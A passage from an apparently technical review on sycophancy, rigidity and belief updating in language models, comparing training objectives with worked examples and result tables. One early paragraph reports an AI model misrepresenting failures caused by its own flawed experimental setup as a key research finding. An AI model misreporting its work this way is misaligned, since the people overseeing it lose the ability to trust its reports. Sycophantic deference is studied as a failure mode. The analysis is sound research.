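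The two biases can offset each other. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma's final confidence was on average 9 points too high if it could see its answer and 30 points too low if the answer was hidden. Someone who tested only the first condition would conclude that the model updates almost correctly, and would miss two large errors.

GPT-4o also showed both patterns. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that RLHF may make models defer to criticism, but they didn't test a base model, so this remains a hypothesis. Simple flattery doesn't explain this deference well, because a model that flatters should also give too much weight to agreement.

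Current models show signs of the same attachment to their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was evaluating, although its own setup had caused them.

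These observations come from finished work and don't include measurements of a model's beliefs before and after it sees evidence. A model might prefer its own report because it wrote it, because it judges quality badly, or because it favors a familiar style. Attributing the same report to someone else, as Kumaran and colleagues did with answers, would help separate these causes.

### How one model can be both sycophantic and rigid

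A model can be both sycophantic and rigid, because these are errors on different questions. Suppose a user disputes 200 of a model's answers, 100 right and 100 wrong, and gives the correct answer whenever the model is wrong. If the model switches to the user's answer 40 times in each group, it gives up 40 correct answers, which is sycophancy, and keeps 60 wrong ones after a valid correction, which is rigidity. It ends with 100 correct answers, the same number it started with.

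Suppose that training cuts the switches to 10 in each group. The model then abandons 30 fewer correct answers but also corrects 30 fewer wrong ones, so it still ends with 100 correct. Gupta and colleagues' results resemble this case, since correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

To reduce both errors, a model has to tell when it should switch and when it shouldn't. It could use its own confidence, the reliability of the person objecting and the quality of the reasons. Gemma responded to the first two, switching more often when it was less confident or the adviser was more accurate, but it gave them the wrong weights. It also responded to whether its earlier answer was on the screen, although that is not evidence about a city's latitude. A model like this will look stubborn until someone challenges it, and then submissive. Raising or lowering its overall rate of switching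 reduces one error but increases the other, so some newer methods reward a model for revising its answer when the evidence warrants it.

### What an agreement reward would do

Only the hint experiments from earlier sections test consistency objectives directly. These include Gupta and colleagues' tests with correct hints and Chua and colleagues' finding that a trained model was still swayed by written arguments for wrong answers. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' games involve reinforcement learning without a consistency term, and the work on supplied documents concerns instruction tuning. The results from the Martingale Score, the latitude experiment and Epoch AI's tasks come from released models, whose training differs in too many ways to isolate the effect of one objective.

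The puzzle game results can be used to predict what would happen if a majority-vote reward replaced the reward for leaving the room. After one failure, the ordinary base models choose the hammer 22% of the time, so the vote would favor the key. After two failures, they choose it 56% of the time, so the vote in large groups would usually favor the hammer. Both votes would push the model in the right direction. A model whose beliefs start out in proportion to the evidence could therefore become more decisive under this reward and still respond to it.

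The outcome would be very different where switching is rare. If a model chooses the hammer in 1 of 23 decisions, the hammer almost never wins a majority vote, so an attempt that switches to it and escapes gets no reward. Rewarding escape taught that switch in 9 of 10 runs with small groups. A majority-vote reward would train it away, and more completely with a larger budget.

Distribution matching would not harm updating as long as the paired prompts contained the same evidence. If a pipeline wrongly treated a repeated error message as padding, it might pair a prompt that reports one failure with one that reports two. Training both toward their average would give the hammer a probability of 39% in each, when the correct probabilities are 21% and 57%. The games could test all these predictions, because the right belief is known at every step.

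## Objectives that penalize drift and rigidity together

Rewarding a model for answers that agree with each other discourages drift but can make the model rigid, while rewarding it for changing its answers can cause drift. To penalize both drift and rigidity, an objective has to measure how far each answer is from the belief that the evidence supports.

### One rewording and one piece of evidence

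Suppose the evidence so far justifies giving statement A a probability of 70%. A user rewords the question without changing its meaning or adding evidence, and then supplies new evidence that is four times as likely if A is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, the odds on A fall from 7:3 to 7:12, a probability of 37%. A correct model assigns A a probability of 70% under both wordings and 37% after the new evidence.

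The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. If the correct probability is p and a model states q, its average score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Even a perfect reasoner's score includes the first part. The second part, the excess loss, comes from stating the wrong probability.

A rigid model that gives 70% throughout passes every paraphrase test. But after the evidence, when the correct probability is 37%, its excess loss is (0.70 − 0.37)², or about 0.11. A drifting model that gives 90% under one wording and 50% under the other has an excess loss of 0.04 on each, although its two answers average 70%. The Brier score therefore penalizes both failures without anyone having to label the rewording irrelevant or the evidence relevant.

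The score requires outcomes for many questions. On a single question, the rigid model scores better than the correct one whenever A turns out to be true, which happens 37% of the time. The average gap between the rigid and correct models reaches twice its standard error after about 34 such questions. The gap between the drifting and correct models takes about 84.

When outcomes are unknown, developers need a substitute for them. Agreement between wordings is the cheapest, but it catches only drift.

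### Adding calibration to correctness

The usual reward for a checkable task pays as much for a lucky guess as for knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q after its answer and changed the reward to

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². For any answer, the best confidence to state is therefore p, and the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. In the running example of a model that is 70% sure of A and 30% sure of B, answering A honestly earns 0.49 and answering B honestly earns 0.09.

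Not every proper scoring rule works here. With the logarithmic score, an honest answer that has a 50% chance of being correct gets −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0. The model would do better to give the wrong answer whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Damani and colleagues show that a bounded rule such as the Brier score can avoid this incentive.

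They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They kept both, one or neither of the needed paragraphs, so the evidence ranged from complete to missing. The table compares the results, and its last two columns show averages over six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
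|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the model's calibration error was as high as if it had given every answer 100% confidence. The Brier term removed nearly all of this error with almost no loss of accuracy, but it removed only about half of the error on the other datasets. A separate classifier, trained to predict when the ordinary model was right, did nearly as well, with errors of 0.07 and 0.24, but required running a second large model.

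The new reward also made the model more consistent without rewarding agreement. The model's stated confidence varied less across lines of reasoning that led to the same answer, and it less often gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

However, the reward does not preserve a 70/30 split in the answers themselves. The expected reward is 0.49 for answering A and 0.09 for answering B, so the optimal model answers A every time and says "70%". A user can still read the uncertainty in the stated number, but someone who estimates confidence by sampling the model repeatedly would be misled. The newer *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier term from the correctness reward, and it uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final answer.

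Neither reward directly scores a change of belief. A developer could extend them to cover belief updates by asking the model for its confidence before and after each piece of evidence and scoring both answers against the outcome.

### Training on good and bad persuasion

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) describes an early attempt to train both abilities together, in which two small models debated trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, some under instructions to resist and others under instructions to accept, so each debate branched into a tree up to four turns deep.

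Stengel-Eskin and colleagues gave a reply one point if its answer was correct, plus all the points that later replies on its branch earned. Whenever two alternative replies gave different answers, the one with more points became the preferred example. The preferred reply sometimes held firm against a wrong claim and sometimes gave in to a right one. The researchers balanced these two kinds of example and trained models on them with direct preference optimization. For comparison, they also trained models on only one kind.

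Half of the test cases challenged a correct answer with a wrong one, and half challenged a wrong answer with a correct one. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers in the first half, then in the second.

| Model | Original | Resist-only | Accept-only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25 / 66 | 65 / 22 | 21 / 63 | 53 / 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 / 59 | 55 / 19 | 28 / 57 | 62 / 60 |
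| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 / 62 | 51 / 14 | 42 / 66 | 80 / 69 |

Resist-only training made all three models 40 to 48 points worse at accepting corrections. Accept-only training made the largest model worse at resisting, but it hardly changed the two smaller ones, which already gave up most of their correct answers. Balanced training improved both abilities in the two Llama models, so it must have changed when they switch answers, not just how often.

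Measuring only the drop in accuracy after a challenge would have hidden the harm from resist-only training. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the original 70B model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%, while the resist-only model's fell by less than half a percentage point. But the resist-only model was right only 44% of the time before the challenge, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. The balanced model scored 73% both before and after the challenge.

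Balanced training also reduced one kind of drift. When the original 70B model discussed trivia questions with the 8B model, the pair's accuracy was 8.7 points lower if the larger model spoke first, although speaking order has no bearing on which answer is correct. After the larger model received balanced training, the order made much less difference.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined what made the balanced 8B model switch answers. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and the rival answer predicted about 96% of its decisions. The other speaker's apparent confidence made no significant difference. The model had learned to pick whichever answer it found more plausible, which works for trivia because models often recognize a correct answer they failed to produce. That strategy gives less reason to expect the model to accept a true but surprising correction from a reliable source.

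The preferences also reward the right answer whether or not the model has the right degree of confidence in it. In the worked example, a model whose confidence in its original answer fell from 70% to 49% would count as just as successful as one whose confidence fell to 1%, because both would have switched answers.

### A reward for selective change

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) builds the contrast between relevant and irrelevant feedback into a reward. The goal was a model that could play a student for teachers to practice on. Such a model starts with a wrong answer caused by a particular misconception, such as adding fractions by adding the numerators and the denominators. It should correct the answer only when the teacher addresses that misconception.

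They wrote three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addresses the student's misconception, misaligned feedback addresses a different one, and generic feedback only states that the answer is wrong. The reward is:

- +1 for changing to the correct answer after targeted feedback, and −1 for not doing so
- −0.5 for changing to the correct answer after misaligned or generic feedback, and +0.5 for not doing so

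If the three kinds of feedback are equally common, the average reward is ⅔[F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)], where F_T, F_M and F_G are the rates of changing to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A model that always makes this change and one that never does both average zero, so a model can average more only by responding to what the feedback contains.

Before training, seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters hardly distinguished between targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. On arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B corrected its answer after 96% of targeted, 94% of misaligned and 93% of generic feedback. The difference in brackets, which Do and colleagues call the Selective Flip Score, did not exceed 0.14 for any model.

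Fine-tuning two of the smaller models on examples of selective behavior raised the score by 0.09 to 0.56, depending on the model and dataset, and reinforcement learning with the reward raised it further. In three of four settings, the models accepted more targeted feedback without accepting more misaligned feedback. In the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B on a dataset with finely divided misconceptions, the model accepted more of both. Most of the improvement came from the examples, so the experiment is better evidence that models can learn selective updating than that this reward is the right way to teach it.

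The reward also defines relevance in a way that suits a simulated student. Being told "That's not correct" doesn't clear up a student's confusion, so the reward penalizes the model for correcting its answer in response. But for an assistant speaking in its own voice, the same remark from a competent teacher is strong evidence that its answer is wrong, so training the assistant with this reward unchanged would make it rigid.

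### Learning from an ideal reasoner

In an artificial task, a program can compute the correct belief, and a model can learn from the program. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-round flight-booking game. In each round, an assistant recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user has one of 624 possible sets of preferences. The program starts by treating all 624 sets as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after every choice.

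The program recommended the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, barely above the 33% expected by chance. Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma. Training it on the flights that users preferred raised its final accuracy to 61%, while training it on the program's guesses, many of which were wrong, raised it to 76%. Training on the guesses also worked better for a Llama and a Qwen model.

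This is surprising, because fine-tuning on real choices uses the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, and with unlimited data should lead to the same probabilities as Bayes' rule. A likely explanation is noise. In the early rounds, a user's real choice depends on preferences that the evidence has not yet revealed, so a model cannot learn to predict it from what it has seen. The program's guess depends only on the evidence so far. A good reasoner's judgments can therefore be a more efficient training signal than outcomes, even when the outcomes are known.

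The skill carried over to tasks outside the training data. Gemma's accuracy on hotel recommendations was 37% before training, 53% after training on real choices and 66% after training on the program's guesses. On shopping for real products, where an ideal reasoner is hard to write, its accuracy was 54%, 61% and 73%, respectively.

A follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), tested the same Gemma models for both drift and updating. The model trained on guesses chose the same flight as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on real choices. Shuffling the order of the evidence, which should not matter, did not significantly affect either model. The model trained on guesses also tended more to be uncertain where the program was. The spread of its probabilities had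 a correlation of 0.61 with the spread of the program's, compared with 0.30 for the other model.

Both models put more probability on their chosen flight than the program's probabilities imply. The algebra predicts this for the model trained on guesses, because its training targets were the program's top choices rather than its probabilities. This doesn't necessarily mean the model is overconfident about the user, since someone who is unsure should still recommend the flight most likely to be right. But a developer who wants the sampled answers to show uncertainty should train on the program's full probabilities.

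Tsvilodub and colleagues also decoded each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activations. The model trained on guesses had more accurate beliefs and made better use of them. Transplanting its beliefs into the other model improved that model's recommendations, but they were still worse than those of the model trained on guesses.

An ideal reasoner is ideal only when its assumptions hold. The program assumes that users always choose according to their preferences, but the 500 people Qiu and colleagues recruited sometimes did not. For these people, the fine-tuned models gave better recommendations than the program they were trained to imitate.

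### Training on the martingale property

The Martingale Score is the slope that relates a change in belief to the starting belief, and computing it requires neither known outcomes nor an ideal reasoner. He et al., who devised the score, suggest using it as a training objective but did not try this. They propose judging such training by whether it also lowers the Brier score on questions with known outcomes.

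That check is essential because a loss that penalizes only predictable changes is zero for a model that never updates, and can also be zero for a model that reads the evidence backward. Suppose the evidence in the worked example appears 80% of the time if A is false and 20% of the time if A is true, or 38% of the time overall. A correct model's probability for A falls from 70% to 37% when the evidence appears and rises to 90% when it does not. A backward model's probability rises to 90% when the evidence appears and falls to 58% when it does not. Both average 70%, so the loss is zero for both models.

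Never updating is also the simplest of these solutions, so martingale training might well lead to it, just as distribution matching might lead to the constant solution.

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later tested a related loss in a setting where a model's probabilities should stay the same. Models answered the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with their own earlier answers in view. Those answers contain no new information about the question, yet Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling.

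The training loss pulls the model's early predictions toward its average predictions a few answers later, and a stop-gradient keeps the later predictions fixed. This loss greatly reduced drift in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Accuracy hardly changed, but the effect on calibration depended on the prompt. The table shows the Llama model's calibration error on three tests. "Sampled answers" are answers the model had given separately, which were then included in the new prompt.

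| Condition | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked directly | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Untrained, five sampled answers | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Trained, one sampled answer | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Trained, five sampled answers | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for rational belief. They also note that their method stabilizes a model's beliefs whether or not those beliefs are correct. Because the models never received outside evidence, the experiment could detect drift but not rigidity. Testing the original proposal would require giving models real evidence and scoring the resulting beliefs.

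### A combined objective

These methods cover different parts of the problem, and developers could combine them. The following objective is a synthesis, not a method that any of these papers tested:

L = λ₁M + λ₂S + λ₃V

- M, for matching, is the squared difference between the model's probabilities under an irrelevant change, such as two wordings of a question. It compares probabilities because rewarding sampled answers for agreeing would push a 70% belief toward certainty.
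- S, for scored updates, is the Brier score of the model's belief before and after relevant evidence. Developers compute it from the outcome or, in an artificial task, from an ideal reasoner's probability.
- V, for variety, applies to questions with several valid answers. It is KL(t‖π), where t is the target share for each answer and π is the share that the model gives it.

The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set the importance of each term. The table applies the terms to five imaginary models, each given the worked example and a request to name a cat. The target for the cat's name is an even split between Luna and Oliver, which the rigid, drifting and dogmatic models match. The table reports S as excess loss, averaged over the two wordings before the evidence is introduced.

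| Model | M | S before evidence | S after evidence | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 70% under both wordings, then 37% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rigid: 70% throughout | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Drifting: 90% and 50%, then 37% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogmatic: 99% under both wordings, then 96% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Repetitive: correct beliefs, but 99% Luna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.61 |

Without S, the rigid model and the dogmatic model both have zero loss. The dogmatic model applies Bayes' rule correctly to new evidence, so it would also pass a test of whether it updates in the right proportion. A model that answers "Yes" to every factual question would go unpenalized too. S is therefore the most important term to keep, although it is the hardest to measure because it is the only one that requires outcomes or an ideal reasoner.

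Without V, the result is the repetitive model again. The Brier score cannot replace V because no outcome makes Luna correct and Oliver wrong. Of the methods described earlier, Spectrum Tuning is closest to V because it fits a model to samples from the target. MARA instead gives equal probability to every response above a quality threshold, and EVOL-RL rewards novelty without setting a target.

Removing M has no such effect in the table, because S still penalizes the drifting model. M is needed only for the much larger set of questions without known outcomes, where S is unavailable and drift would otherwise return.

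The objective doesn't penalize rigidity on unscored questions. Developers would have to hope that the habit of updating carries over to them from the scored ones. The evidence for this is encouraging but incomplete. The effects of Bayesian teaching carried over from flights to shopping, but training with the Brier reward left calibration error seven times as large on other datasets as on the training dataset.

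The objective also has to specify which probability it uses. For factual questions, the model's stated confidence is enough for M and S, and the model can give its best answer every time. V has to use how often each answer appears across samples, because a user who asks for a cat's name wants a name rather than a distribution.

### Deciding what is relevant

M requires someone to sort changes into relevant and irrelevant ones, and mistakes can train the fault that the objective should prevent. Suppose a pipeline wrongly marks the evidence in the worked example as irrelevant. M then pulls the beliefs before and after the evidence together, while S pulls them toward 70% and 37%. If the squared difference in M and each of the two Brier scores have equal weight, the optimum is 59% before the evidence and 48% after it. The model moves 11 points instead of 33, and without S it would not move at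 all.

The opposite mistake does less harm under this objective. If the pipeline marks a harmless rewording as relevant, M no longer covers it, but S still rewards the model for keeping its belief at 70%. The selective-update reward lacks this protection because it rewards the change itself, so mislabeling irrelevant feedback as targeted would train the model to drift. Scoring the final belief is therefore safer than rewarding the model for changing it.

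Where outcomes are known, they can settle much of the question of relevance. If users who claim expertise are right more often in the training data, the model learns from S to move toward their answers, and nobody has to decide in advance how much weight they deserve. But the developer still chooses the data. If every suggestion in the data is wrong, as in Han and colleagues' training prompts, a model trained with a proper scoring rule will learn to ignore suggestions. In Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' balanced test, challengers are right exactly half the time. Users of a deployed assistant are unlikely to be right at either rate, and their accuracy probably differs between a medical office and a trivia forum.

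Without outcomes, developers have to use their own judgment or a model's. Pres and colleagues favor using a model as the judge. But a judge that shares the trained model's mistaken belief may classify a valid correction as noise, and training would then reinforce the mistake.

For questions of value, Pres and colleagues describe an objective for users who belong to groups with different principles. Answers should stay the same within a group and differ between groups only on prompts where the principles conflict. A separate function has to mark the prompts where the user's group is relevant. Pres and colleagues suggest that a language model could perform this function too, and they want users to state their group so that the system does not infer it from protected attributes. But someone still has to write each group's principles, and no outcome would show whether the marking was right.

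The target t in the variety term has the same difficulty. If 60% of people hold one view and 40% another, a developer could have the model express the views in those proportions, express them equally often, or describe both in every answer. A survey of people's views cannot determine which of these three options users should receive.
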